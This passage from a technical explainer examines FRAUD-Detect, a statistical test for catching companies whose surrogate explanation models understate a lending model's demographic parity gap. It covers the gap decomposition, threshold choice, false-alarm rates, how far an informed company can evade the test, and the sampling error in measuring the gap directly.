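$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{300}+\tfrac{1}{200}+\tfrac{1}{200}+\tfrac{1}{300}\right) \approx 0.008$$

for the 1,000 applicants in the example, and about 0.08 for 100 applicants in the same proportions.

### Splitting the hidden gap into two parts

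Shamsabadi and colleagues derive the test from their Theorem 1, which relates the T and F rates to the amount of the parity gap that a surrogate hides. If the black box approves a share $p_a$ of group $a$, the surrogate approves a share $T_a p_a + F_a(1-p_a)$. Subtracting group 1's share from group 0's gives the surrogate's parity gap. Writing $T_0$ as $T_1 + (T_0 - T_1)$, doing the same for $F_0$, and collecting terms gives

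$$\Delta_I = (T_1 - F_1)\,\Delta_B + (T_0 - T_1)\,p_0 + (F_0 - F_1)(1-p_0).$$

The hidden gap is therefore

$$\Delta_B - \Delta_I = \underbrace{\Delta_B\,(1 + F_1 - T_1)}_{\text{"irreducible" part}} + \underbrace{(T_1 - T_0)\,p_0 + (F_1 - F_0)(1-p_0)}_{\text{part from unequal rates}}.$$

The researchers call the first part irreducible because it is the shrinkage that any imperfect surrogate produces even when its rates are equal for both groups.

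For the honest surrogate, the irreducible part is $0.20 \times (1 + 0.12 - 0.88) = 0.048$ and the other part is zero, so the surrogate understates the gap by 0.048. For the fairwashed surrogate, the irreducible part is $0.20 \times (1 + 0.183 - 0.975) \approx 0.042$. Its T rates and its F rates each differ by 0.158 between the groups, which adds $0.158 \times 0.6 = 0.095$ and $0.158 \times 0.4 = 0.063$. The total is 0.20, which is the whole gap, and about four-fifths of it comes from the unequal rates.

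The size of the irreducible part depends on the surrogate as well as on the black box. If the honest surrogate had a T rate of 0.98 and an F rate of 0.02, the irreducible part would be 0.008 instead of 0.048. It can also depend on how the auditor numbers the groups. The irreducible part is zero for the surrogate that rejects 100 people in group 0 and copies every other decision, because that surrogate makes no errors in group 1. If the group numbers are swapped, it is 0.067, although the surrogate hides a gap of 0.20 either way. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that either group could serve as the reference.

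### Can a company avoid understating the gap?

According to the theorem, if the black box violates demographic parity, "completely eliminating fairwashing is impossible". Here "fairwashing" means any understatement of the gap, whether or not the company intended it. The claim is true when the surrogate makes errors at the same rates in both groups, because the second part of the understatement is then zero and the first is positive unless the surrogate is perfect.

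An imperfect surrogate can still show the black box's full gap. Suppose the lender's surrogate turns 30 approvals into rejections and 30 rejections into approvals in each group. It contradicts the black box about 120 people, so its fidelity is 88%, but it approves 300 people in group 0 and 200 in group 1, as the black box does. Its gap is therefore also 0.20. In the formula, the T rates are 0.90 for group 0 and 0.85 for group 1, and the F rates are 0.15 and 0.10. The irreducible part is 0.05 and the part from unequal rates is −0.05, so they cancel.

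The proof misses such cases because it assumes that $T_0 - T_1$ and $F_0 - F_1$ have fixed signs. It introduces both differences as non-negative, with the claim that this loses no generality. But renumbering the groups reverses both differences, so it can't make them both non-negative if one is positive and the other negative. Renumbering also reverses the sign of the black box's gap. In addition, the proof first defines the differences as the amounts by which group 1's rates exceed group 0's, but then uses them in the algebra with the opposite sign.

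The decomposition is correct if each difference keeps its sign. However, the proof assumes that $T_0 - T_1$ and $F_0 - F_1$ are non-negative, which excludes the case that deliberate fairwashing relies on. If both differences were non-negative, no surrogate could hide more than the irreducible part, and the fairwashed surrogate would hide at most 0.042 instead of 0.20.

The same assumption supports the researchers' claim that the test won't wrongly implicate a company with a fair black box. Suppose a black box approves half of each group, and a surrogate has T rates of 0.95 and 0.85 and F rates of 0.15 and 0.25. The surrogate approves 55% of both groups, so neither model has a parity gap and the company has no gap to hide. But the surrogate is more accurate for group 0, so its group divergence is 0.08. Balagopalan and colleagues found this kind of imbalance when they measured the fidelity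 of honest surrogates by group.

### Where the score and the hidden gap disagree

The second claim in Theorem 1 is that measuring the T and F rates is sufficient to detect fairwashing. An auditor who also knows how many people the black box approved in each group can calculate the hidden gap from these rates. But the group divergence measures only how far apart the groups' rates are, not whether the differences narrow or widen the surrogate's gap.

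The table gives the results of the formulas for the surrogates above and for three rules from the income and home ownership example. A negative hidden gap means the surrogate shows more discrimination than the black box.

| Surrogate | Gap it shows | Gap it hides | Irreducible part | Part from unequal rates | $C_{KL}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, equal rates | 0.152 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |
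| Fairwashed, errors in both groups | 0 | 0.20 | 0.042 | 0.158 | 0.34 |
| Fairwashed, rejects 100 more in group 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | infinite |
| 30 errors in each direction per group | 0.20 | 0 | 0.050 | −0.050 | 0.023 |
| Approve if high income or homeowner | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.043 | −0.023 | 0.007 |
| Approve if high income | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| Approve if homeowner | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.053 | −0.093 | 0.079 |

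FRAUD-Detect works well on the two surrogates that hide the whole gap, but it is much less useful for the three rules at the bottom. The income rule hides 0.08 of the gap and scores 0.012, barely more than the honest rule. With 1,000 people, chance alone would give an honest surrogate a score larger than the difference between the two. The homeowner rule exaggerates the gap, which would make a company look less fair, yet it scores more than six times as high as the income rule. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore flag the homeowner rule but miss the income rule.

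Shamsabadi and colleagues exclude such surrogates by assumption, but an auditor can't, because an honest company's surrogate may have a larger or smaller parity gap than the black box. The simplest safeguard is to compare the two gaps first and run the test only if the surrogate's is smaller.

The auditor could also use the part from unequal rates instead of the divergence. This part can be positive or negative, never becomes infinite, and measures the hidden gap in the gap's own units. In the table, it is clearly positive for both fairwashed surrogates, slightly positive for the income rule and negative for the other two rules. The auditor still couldn't use it to show that a lender chose the income rule dishonestly, and its exact value depends on the choice of reference group.

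### The experiments

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on Adult Income, COMPAS and Bank Marketing, the bank-customer data from the 2021 fairwashing experiments. The sensitive attributes were gender, race and age, respectively. They divided age into two groups, people between 30 and 60 and everyone else. On each dataset, they trained the same four kinds of black box as in the 2021 experiments and explained each one with a logistic regression and a decision tree. They ran each of the 24 combinations on ten random splits of the data, in the same proportions as before.

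The black boxes' parity gaps on the suing set averaged 0.21 to 0.27 on COMPAS, 0.12 to 0.17 on Adult Income and 0.07 to 0.10 on Bank Marketing. The researchers fitted surrogates to the black boxes' decisions with Fairlearn, a public software library for fair classification, and gradually tightened the limit on the surrogates' parity gap. They then plotted the surrogates' gap and the group divergence against the limit.

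In general, the group divergence rose as the surrogate's gap fell. Shamsabadi and colleagues report differences of more than 0.6 between honest and fairwashed surrogates, and conclude that the divergence is significantly larger for fairwashed ones. An appendix gives average values at "5%" and "50%" fairwashing. It doesn't define these percentages, but they are presumably the share of the gap that the company removes. Each cell below gives the average at 5% and then at 50%.

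| Dataset | Surrogate | AdaBoost | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Tree | 0.105 / 0.206 | 0.136 / 0.185 | 0.149 / 0.227 | 0.170 / 0.248 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.101 / 0.164 | 0.143 / 0.231 | 0.145 / 0.215 | 0.164 / 0.261 |
| Adult Income | Tree | 0.128 / 0.148 | 0.134 / 0.154 | 0.154 / 0.170 | 0.153 / 0.196 |
| Adult Income | Logistic regression | 0.132 / 0.170 | 0.128 / 0.213 | 0.151 / 0.207 | 0.148 / 0.200 |
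| Bank Marketing | Tree | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.045 / 0.046 | 0.048 / 0.054 | 0.053 / 0.059 |
| Bank Marketing | Logistic regression | 0.033 / 0.036 | 0.042 / 0.049 | 0.045 / 0.048 | 0.052 / 0.053 |

These averages show a weaker effect than the paper's main text reports. The text states that for decision trees explaining the random forest on COMPAS, halving the parity gap multiplies the group divergence by four. In the table, the divergence rises from 0.149 to 0.227, a factor of 1.5. The two comparisons may start from slightly different surrogates, one with no fairwashing and one with 5%, but that hardly accounts for the discrepancy. The largest increase for any of the 24 combinations is from 0.105 to 0.206, a little less than double.

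The averages also conflict with the paper's expectation that honest surrogates have a divergence near zero. With only 5% fairwashing, the surrogates on COMPAS and Adult Income scored between 0.10 and 0.17. Chance can't explain this, because it should add only about 0.01 in a COMPAS suing set of about 1,000 people.

One likely reason is that a simple surrogate makes most of its errors on borderline applicants. In the group with fewer approvals, a larger share of the approved applicants are borderline, and a smaller share of the rejected applicants are. Both the T rate and the F rate then tend to be lower in that group, even if the company fitted its surrogate honestly. The honest rule about income and home ownership has this pattern, with T rates of 0.967 and 0.95 and F rates of 0.20 and 0.167. Consistent with this, Shamsabadi and colleagues observed that the surrogates often had a higher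 group divergence in splits where the black box had a larger parity gap.

Such differences widen the surrogate's gap, whereas fairwashing narrows it. Mild fairwashing can therefore bring the groups' rates closer together and lower the score. Stronger fairwashing can then push the rates apart in the opposite direction and raise the score again. The three rules in the earlier table follow this pattern. As their gap falls from 0.24 to 0.18 and then 0.12, the score falls from 0.079 to 0.007 and then rises slightly to 0.012.

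This may partly explain why the score barely responded to fairwashing on Bank Marketing. With trees explaining AdaBoost, it even fell from 0.035 to 0.034 on average. The small gaps there are probably another reason, since halving a gap of 0.07 requires changing few decisions and so moves the rates little.

In several splits of the experiments, the honest surrogate's parity gap also differed from the black box's. It was usually smaller, so the surrogate unintentionally understated the black box's unfairness. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of simple models.

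### Whether one threshold can serve everywhere

No single threshold would work on all three datasets. On Bank Marketing, the highest average at 50% fairwashing is 0.059, while on COMPAS and Adult Income, the lowest average at 5% is 0.101. A threshold low enough to catch a typical company that hides half its gap on Bank Marketing would therefore also flag a typical, nearly honest company on the other two datasets.

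Higher thresholds would raise fewer false alarms but miss more fairwashing. At 0.2, none of the 24 averages at 5% would exceed the threshold. The averages for half-hidden gaps would exceed it in six of eight combinations on COMPAS, but in only two of eight on Adult Income and none on Bank Marketing, so the test would miss substantial fairwashing on those two datasets.

Shamsabadi and colleagues advise choosing a threshold just above the irreducible part of the hidden gap, to separate accidental from deliberate understatement, and they propose no universal value. But the irreducible part is a difference between approval rates and the group divergence is not, so the two have no fixed relation. In the running example, the honest surrogate has an irreducible part of 0.048 and a divergence of zero, while the fairwashed one has a slightly smaller irreducible part and a divergence of 0.34.

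An appendix is meant to connect the two. It derives lower and upper bounds on a simplified version of the divergence from the surrogate's error rates and its irreducible part, with each group as the reference in turn. It recommends any value between the bounds as the threshold. But if an auditor computed the bounds from the submitted surrogate, its simplified divergence would always lie between them, so no surrogate could exceed the upper bound and almost every surrogate would exceed the lower one. The bounds could serve as a threshold only if the auditor took the error rates from a separate, honest surrogate.

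The bounds also rest on an assumption that fairwashed surrogates can violate. In each group, the share of rejections that the surrogate turns into approvals must not exceed the share of approvals it turns into rejections. In group 1 of the running example, the fairwashed surrogate turns 0.183 of rejections into approvals but only 0.025 of approvals into rejections. The researchers justify the assumption by arguing that falsely accusing a company is worse than missing a case of fairwashing. But the rates in the formula describe the surrogate's mistakes about applicants, not the auditor's mistakes about companies.

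A threshold therefore has to suit the decisions and the kind of surrogate. The auditor could fit several honest surrogates to the complainants' decisions, compute their group divergences, and check whether the company's surrogate has an unusually high divergence by comparison. A divergence of 0.15 would be normal for a tree on Adult Income but nearly three times the typical value on Bank Marketing, even for a company that hid half its gap.

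### How often an alarm would be right

Shamsabadi and colleagues show how the average score changes, but they don't report what share of fairwashed surrogates a given threshold would catch or how many honest ones it would flag. Their results for trees explaining the random forest on COMPAS allow a rough estimate. The average scores were 0.149 ± 0.040 at 5% fairwashing and 0.227 ± 0.095 at 50%. If the margins are standard deviations over the ten splits and the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.188, halfway between the averages, would catch 66% of the surrogates that hide half the gap and flag 16% of the nearly honest ones.

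Even a somewhat better test would raise mostly false alarms if few companies fairwash. Nobody knows how many do, but suppose 5% do, and the test detects 80% of fairwashed surrogates and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 companies, the auditor would catch 40 of the 50 that fairwash, but would also flag 190 of the 950 honest ones. Only 40 of the 230 alarms, about 17%, would be correct. The rates estimated from COMPAS give almost the same percentage.

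For half of its alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the test could flag at most about 4% of honest companies. On COMPAS, under the same assumptions as before, that would require a threshold of about 0.22, and the test would then miss nearly half of the surrogates that hide 50% of the gap.

A low score is more informative in this calculation. Of the 770 companies that pass, 10 (1.3%) fairwashed their surrogates, compared with 5% of all companies tested. But a low score is weaker evidence of honesty if dishonest companies know about the test and can fit their surrogates to pass it.

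An alarm is also more likely to be right if the auditor already has other reasons to suspect the company. If half of the tested companies are dishonest, perhaps because the auditor tests only those with large parity gaps and credible complaints, 80% of the alarms will be right. The test is therefore better suited to deciding which suspicious companies to investigate further than to screening every company that submits a surrogate.

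### Later work

Shamsabadi and colleagues have published their code, but no one appears to have independently replicated the experiments, or extended FRAUD-Detect to other fairness measures or to decisions with more than two outcomes. The researchers suggested both extensions and warned that each would need additional assumptions about the data.

Later papers have mostly cited the method briefly. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* describes it as a comparison of fidelity across subpopulations, and notes that some divergence is inevitable when a surrogate is imperfect. The scores of nearly honest surrogates on COMPAS and Adult Income are consistent with this caution. But the description omits the method's main advantage, that it counts the two kinds of error separately. The paper also repeats Shamsabadi and colleagues' claim that fairwashing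 can't be eliminated, but omits the condition that the surrogate's error rates be equal in both groups.

A fuller evaluation of FRAUD-Detect could report how often it detects fairwashing. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) does this for a different kind of audit, which looks for inconsistencies between two sources of data instead of examining a surrogate. On Adult Income, the researchers first found how much manipulation a company would need to bring its disparate impact, the ratio between the groups' approval rates, to at least 80%. They then measured how often their test detected that much manipulation. The detection rate varied with the manipulation technique and was highest, at 80%, when the company flipped decisions at random. When the company shifted scores, the rate was 57%. These percentages aren't comparable with any FRAUD-Detect results,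 but researchers could calculate similar ones by fitting many honest and fairwashed surrogates to the same suing sets and counting how many of each exceed a threshold.

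## A company that knows the test and tries to pass it

The search that produced the fairwashed surrogates in the FRAUD-Detect experiments did not account for the test. A real company could, because Shamsabadi and colleagues published both the method and the code. The company also has everything the auditor uses: the suing set, its own decisions and the surrogate. It can therefore compute its group divergence before it answers the auditor, and if it also knows the threshold, it can be sure of passing. The auditor needs to know how much of a parity gap such a company can still hide.

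### Equal error rates and a gap of zero

According to Theorem 2 in Shamsabadi and colleagues' appendix, a surrogate with a parity gap of zero can't have the same T rate and the same F rate in both groups. Equal rates mean a group divergence of zero, so the theorem implies that a company that hides its whole gap can't get a perfect score.

The theorem is nearly right, but it needs two exceptions. When the rates are equal, the surrogate's gap is $T-F$ times the black box's. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of each group that the black box approves, a gap of zero therefore requires

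$$(T-F)(p_0-p_1) = 0.$$

One of the two factors must therefore be zero. Either the black box has no parity gap, or the surrogate approves people at the same rate whether the black box approved or rejected them. In the second case, the surrogate's decisions carry no information about the black box's decisions within a group. The theorem holds in all other cases.

The printed proof arrives at a different exception because one step mistakenly has $T-F$ on the right-hand side of the equation instead of zero. Dividing by $T-F$ then gives $p_0 = 1 + p_1$, which is possible only if the black box approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. Shamsabadi and colleagues dismiss this case because such a black box would decide by the sensitive attribute alone. But this black box has the largest possible gap, and by the formula above, a surrogate with equal rates would show a gap of $T-F$, not zero.

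The correct exceptions only slightly weaken the theorem's message. A company with a fair black box has no gap to hide, and a surrogate that ignores the black box will often have low fidelity. However, FRAUD-Detect doesn't check fidelity. A surrogate that approved half of all applicants by the last digit of their application number would pass, because its T and F rates would be about 0.5 in both groups.

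### What equal rates cost in fidelity

A company can also hide part of its gap. By the same formula, a surrogate with equal rates hides half of the gap when $T-F = 0.5$. If the surrogate is equally accurate about approvals and rejections, then $T = 0.75$, $F = 0.25$, and its fidelity is 75%.

In the running example, that surrogate approves 275 people in group 0 and 225 in group 1, so it shows a gap of 0.10 instead of 0.20. It differs from the black box on 250 of the 1,000 applicants. Without the test, the lender could hide the same amount of the gap with a surrogate that differs on only 50 applicants, a fidelity of 95%. Requiring zero divergence therefore means the lender needs five times as many errors to hide this much of the gap.

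If the auditor also requires 88% fidelity, the lender can hide at most 0.048 of the gap at zero divergence. The honest surrogate, which has the same fidelity, understates the gap by the same amount. Together, the two requirements would leave a dishonest lender with no advantage over an honest one, which neither requirement achieves alone.

This result depends on the black box approving about half of all applicants. Suppose it approves a share $p$ overall, and the company wants to hide a share $h$ of the gap with equal rates. The company loses the least fidelity if all the surrogate's errors concern the rarer decision, so the highest fidelity it can reach is

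$$1 - h\,\min(p,\,1-p).$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $h = 0.5$, this gives the 75% above. But if the black box approves only 10% of applicants, a surrogate with equal rates can hide half the gap at 95% fidelity, or the whole gap at 90% by rejecting everyone. No auditor would accept a surrogate that rejects everyone, but a less extreme version could look like an ordinary explanation that is somewhat too strict.

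An auditor could avoid this problem by setting a minimum for $T-F$ instead of for fidelity. When the rates are equal, $T-F$ is exactly the share of the gap that the surrogate shows, however many applicants the black box approves. A minimum of 0.9 would limit the hidden share to a tenth. But the honest surrogate in the running example has a $T-F$ of only 0.76, and an honest surrogate may do worse when approvals are rare and hard to predict. The auditor would have to find out what honest surrogates achieve on the same decisions before choosing a minimum.

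### What a threshold above zero allows

No auditor can demand a divergence of exactly zero, because chance alone raises an honest surrogate's score above zero. Theorem 2 doesn't cover thresholds above zero, but it is possible to extend it with Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For two yes-or-no distributions it gives $D(p\,\|\,q) \ge 2(p-q)^2$, so a low divergence means that the rates can't be far apart. Applied to the two parts of the hidden gap, it implies that a surrogate with a group divergence of at most $\delta$ satisfies

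$$\Delta_B - \Delta_I \;\le\; \Delta_B\,(1+F_1-T_1) + \sqrt{\tfrac{\delta}{2}\left(p_0^2+(1-p_0)^2\right)}.$$

Shamsabadi and colleagues call the first term irreducible, and the second is the most that unequal rates can add. In the running example, the second term is 0.05 for a threshold of 0.01, 0.16 for 0.10 and 0.23 for 0.20. With the honest surrogate's first term of 0.048, the bound for a threshold of 0.10 is larger than the whole gap of 0.20. The auditor therefore gets a useful guarantee only from a strict threshold.

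A company may not be able to achieve every gap that the bound allows. The next table gives gaps that a surrogate can achieve in the running example if it can single out any individual and has the same pattern of errors as the fairwashed one. Other patterns might allow slightly smaller gaps. The black box's gap is 0.20.

| Threshold on $C_{KL}$ | Gap shown at 95% fidelity | Gap shown at 88% fidelity | Gap shown at 75% fidelity |
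|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0 |

If the auditor requires 75% fidelity, the lender can hide almost all of the gap even with a threshold of 0.05, but at 95% it has to show more than half of the gap even with a threshold of 0.20. In this example, the fidelity requirement protects the auditor at least as much as the threshold does.

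Small increases in the threshold matter most near zero. At 88% fidelity, raising it from 0 to 0.01 lets the lender hide another 0.03 of the gap, as much as raising it from 0.10 to 0.20 does. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between the groups' rates, so small differences add almost nothing to it. An auditor who allows a small margin for chance therefore lets the lender hide a noticeable part of the gap.

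A readable surrogate has less freedom than these calculations assume. The difference depends on the data and the kind of surrogate, so measuring it requires experiments.

### The experiment

Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated an informed company that looks for the surrogate with the smallest parity gap while keeping two quantities below fixed limits: the surrogate's loss, which stands in for low fidelity, and its group divergence. In symbols, the company solves

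$$\text{minimise } \Delta_I \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(I) \le v \;\text{ and }\; C_{KL} \le \delta,$$

with all quantities computed on the suing set. This is the search by Coston and colleagues for the ends of the fairness range, with a limit on the divergence added. The researchers explained the same four kinds of black box on COMPAS, Adult Income and Bank Marketing. They used only logistic regressions as surrogates and tried six thresholds: 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20.

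They report that the limit on the divergence considerably narrowed the range of gaps in all cases, and that low thresholds made fairwashing difficult. Their text gives exact figures for one case, AdaBoost on COMPAS, where the black box had a parity gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.20, the informed company could find a surrogate with a gap of 0.0, so it could still hide the whole gap. With a threshold of 0.10, the smallest gap was 0.107, half the black box's.

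The researchers describe these surrogates as having high fidelity, which is generous for COMPAS. Their plotted fidelity ranges from 66% to 85% for AdaBoost and reaches 90% only for the random forest. In the 2021 fairwashing experiments, honest logistic regressions agreed with their black boxes on 93 to 94% of people in COMPAS. An auditor who knew this and required 90% would have rejected every surrogate in the AdaBoost experiment, including the one with no gap.

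A fidelity requirement would help less on the other two datasets. On Adult Income, the plotted fidelity of the informed company's surrogates ranges from about 90 to 96%, while honest logistic regressions scored 94 to 95% in 2021. On Bank Marketing, the surrogates range from about 95 to 98%, and the honest regressions scored 97 to 98%. Many of the company's surrogates were nearly as faithful as honest ones, so the auditor would have to rely mainly on the threshold.

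### Honest surrogates above the stricter threshold

A threshold of 0.10, which the COMPAS results might seem to favor over 0.20, would flag about half of the nearly honest logistic regressions explaining AdaBoost on that dataset, because their average divergence was 0.101. These explanations had only 5% fairwashing.

The table below estimates how the two thresholds would work in this setting, using the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for trees on COMPAS. The reported margins here are 0.029 at 5% fairwashing and 0.075 at 50%.

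| Threshold | Nearly honest surrogates flagged | Surrogates flagged that hide half the gap, fitted without regard to the test | Smallest gap an informed company can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51% | 80% | 0.107 |
| 0.20 | under 1% | 32% | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the test would catch four-fifths of the companies that hide half the gap without knowing about the test. An informed company could hide the same amount and pass every time, while half of the nearly honest companies would fail. With a threshold of 0.20, almost no honest company would fail, but an informed one could hide the whole gap. A threshold near 0.15 would flag about 5% of nearly honest surrogates, and the smallest gap an informed company could show at that threshold must lie between 0 and 0.107.

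Even lower thresholds would restrict the informed company further, but they would be unusable on these data. A threshold of 0.07 would flag about 86% of the nearly honest surrogates, and 0.05 would flag about 96%.

Part of the problem is that the divergence does not show the direction of the difference between groups. In the running example, a surrogate with 88% fidelity and a divergence of 0.10 can show a gap of 0.06 or one of 0.25. An honest company may reach the permitted divergence through errors that widen its gap, while an informed company may reach it through errors that narrow the gap. An auditor who instead used the signed part from unequal rates could set a stricter limit without flagging honest companies whose errors widen the gap.

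On Bank Marketing, a company would hardly need to know about the test to pass it, because a typical logistic regression that hid half the gap would pass at thresholds of 0.07, 0.10 or 0.20 without any attempt to lower its score.

A similar overlap occurs with counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A company can often choose among several. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* reports experiments in which deliberate selection often affected the usual measures of quality less than ordinary variation among explanations did, which makes a manipulated explanation hard to recognise by its score.

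### How strong the evidence of robustness is

Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude from the experiment that FRAUD-Detect is robust to an informed company. They state in their introduction that a company trying to evade the test "only achieves parity gaps greater than 10%", and that this negates fairwashing. Their result at a threshold of 0.20 contradicts the first claim. The 10% figure also can't be a general minimum, since the black boxes on Bank Marketing had average gaps of only 0.07 to 0.10 to begin with.

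A surrogate with a gap of 0.107 can still be fairwashing when the black box's true gap is 0.214. In their 2019 experiments with LaundryML, Aïvodji and colleagues selected rule lists whose gap was at most half the black box's, and this surrogate would have qualified. A regulator that tolerates small gaps might act on a gap of 0.214 but not on one of 0.107.

In their conclusion, the researchers claim more cautiously that a company can't evade the test without significantly degrading fidelity. The arithmetic for equal rates supports this when the black box approves about half of all applicants, and the low fidelity on COMPAS is consistent with it. This tradeoff is also a reason to check fidelity alongside the divergence, because the loss of fidelity protects the auditor only if the auditor would reject the resulting surrogate.

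The experiment may also understate how much unfairness an informed company can hide. Each surrogate the search finds proves that a company could hide that much, but the search may miss surrogates that hide more. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their search missed the smallest possible gap on Adult Income, though they report that it converged on COMPAS and Bank Marketing. The true range of gaps on Adult Income may therefore be wider than the one they plot, which would make the test weaker.

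The researchers attribute the problem to the form of the divergence. The original search relies on giving each person a weight, but the group divergence contains logarithms of ratios between rates, so it doesn't split into one term per person. They planned to study tests with linear constraints, which would be easier to search. An easier search would make it easier to measure how well a test resists evasion, but a dishonest company could use it too.

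The search may also have missed some faithful surrogates because it limited the logistic loss rather than the number of disagreements. It covered only logistic regressions, although a company may be free to send a decision tree or a rule list. On COMPAS in the 2021 experiments, decision trees with half the black box's gap had higher fidelity than the corresponding logistic regressions, so an informed company might do better with a tree.

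How hard the test is to evade is a separate question from how hard it is to run. Popoola and Sheppard state that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard, citing *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (Carranza, Pai and colleagues, 2023). That short position paper discusses monitoring AI models that might secretly pursue aims of their own. It doesn't mention fairwashing and contains no proof about computational difficulty, so it doesn't support the claim, and auditors shouldn't treat the claim as an established limit on any of the tests.

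Popoola and Sheppard may have had a different result in mind. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that checking a classifier for unfairness across a rich collection of subgroups is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance when no rule is perfect. Both problems are hard in the worst case, although practical methods often succeed. But the result is about finding a mistreated subgroup, not whether a company chose its surrogate to mislead. An auditor running FRAUD-Detect on two known groups only has to count eight kinds of cases and apply a formula.

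### Secret thresholds and new complainants

An auditor could keep the threshold secret, so the company couldn't be sure of passing. But the company could still fit a few honest surrogates to its own decisions and estimate their divergence. If it kept its own divergence near that level, the auditor couldn't flag it without also flagging many honest companies. For AdaBoost on COMPAS, that level is about 0.10, where the company can hide half its gap. Secrecy would therefore mainly deter companies that wanted to hide more than that.

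The auditor could gain more by computing the divergence on complainants whose identities the company didn't know when it fitted the surrogate. Suppose the lender in the running example faces a threshold of 0.10, and the auditor tests its surrogate on another 1,000 applicants who resemble the first. A surrogate that scored just below the threshold on the original applicants would fail on the new ones about half the time, because its score would vary by chance by about 0.04 in either direction. To pass nine times out of ten, the lender would have to aim for a divergence of about 0.05. At 88% fidelity, its surrogate would then show a gap of about 0.09 instead of 0.06, still hiding more than half of the true gap of 0.20.

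## Measuring the black box directly and repeating the explanation procedure

An auditor can check whether a lender discriminates without using the surrogate, because the complainants have sent in the decisions they received. If the auditor also knows each person's group, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives the black box's parity gap. In the running example, the gap is 60% minus 40%, or 0.20. A surrogate with a gap of zero misdescribes those decisions, and the auditor can see this without computing a group divergence or choosing a threshold for it.

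Anyone who can run FRAUD-Detect can make this comparison, because it requires the same data. Shamsabadi and colleagues reject it because the two gaps can also differ for innocent reasons. For the honest surrogate, they differ by 0.048. But this objection matters only if the auditor needs to prove intent.

### When intent matters

A regulator that wants to fine a lender for misleading it needs evidence of intent, and so does an auditor deciding whether to trust the lender's other statements. The complainants mostly want to know whether the lender treated them unfairly. The measured gap of 0.20 is relevant to that question regardless of why the lender chose its explanation.

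The auditor can also reject a surrogate without accusing anyone. Shamsabadi and colleagues require a good surrogate to reproduce the black box's fairness as well as its decisions. A surrogate that shows none of the gap fails this requirement even if the lender fitted it in good faith. The auditor can ask for a better one or require the lender to report the measured gap alongside the surrogate.

The gap alone doesn't explain why the lender approved more people in group 0. The lender may reply that incomes differ between the groups. A surrogate that showed a similar gap without using group membership could support that claim, but one that approves both groups equally often can't. Applicants whom the lender rejected but its own fairwashed surrogate would approve can also ask why the stated rules did not apply to them. There are 55 such applicants in group 1 and 5 in group 0.

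### Sampling error

For the complainants themselves, the measured gap is exact. Sampling error arises when the auditor uses them to estimate the gap among all applicants. If the auditor has a random sample of $n_0$ and $n_1$ people from the two groups, and the black box approves shares $p_0$ and $p_1$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}}.$$

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error of the gap. With approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is ±0.14 for 100 people per group and ±0.04 for 1,000. A measured gap of 0.20 is therefore compatible with a true gap of 0.06 to 0.34 in the smaller sample and 0.16 to 0.24 in the larger one.

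The auditor can get a more precise estimate of how much the surrogate hides than of the gap itself. Both models decide on the same people, so the people on whom they agree cancel out of the comparison, and only the disagreements add noise. The table gives 95% margins of error for the running example. The last column assumes that the company did not fit the surrogate to the people in the sample.

| People in each group | Margin on the black box's gap of 0.20 | Margin on the 0.20 that the fairwashed surrogate hides |
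|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.30 | ±0.21 |
| 100 | ±0.14 | ±0.09 |
| 500 | ±0.06 | ±0.04 |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 | ±0.03 |

With 100 people per group, the auditor can be confident that the surrogate understates the gap by at least 11 percentage points, but still quite unsure how large the true gap is. With 20 per group, neither estimate is very useful.

The margin of error on the gap depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. In a sample of 1,000 people, it is ±0.06 with two groups of 500 but ±0.10 if only 100 people are from the minority.

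Querying a model about more people helps an auditor far more than seeing inside the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small neural networks on synthetic data, with a wide range of parity gaps. They also trained probes, networks that estimate a model's gap from its answers to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. For all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Letting the probe see the model's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers point out that a parity gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. A company's wish to keep its model secret is therefore a weak reason to refuse this kind of audit.

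An auditor can't use their error figures to decide how many complainants to find, though. For approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the plain difference between the groups' rates has an average error of about 0.41 with 4 people and 0.08 with 100, a much larger improvement than the probes'. The probes probably improved less because they started with a lower error, having learned from 1,155 other models which gaps were common. An auditor investigating one lender has no collection of models with known gaps to learn from.

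### Who complains, and which group they belong to

These margins assume a random sample of applicants, but complainants are not a random sample. The formal definitions that Shamsabadi and colleagues use likewise treat the suing set as a draw from the general population.

Suppose that half of the people the lender rejected complain, but only one in twenty of those it approved. Group 0 then has 15 approved and 100 rejected complainants, and group 1 has 10 and 150. The approval rates among complainants are 13% and 6%, so the measured gap is 0.07 instead of 0.20.

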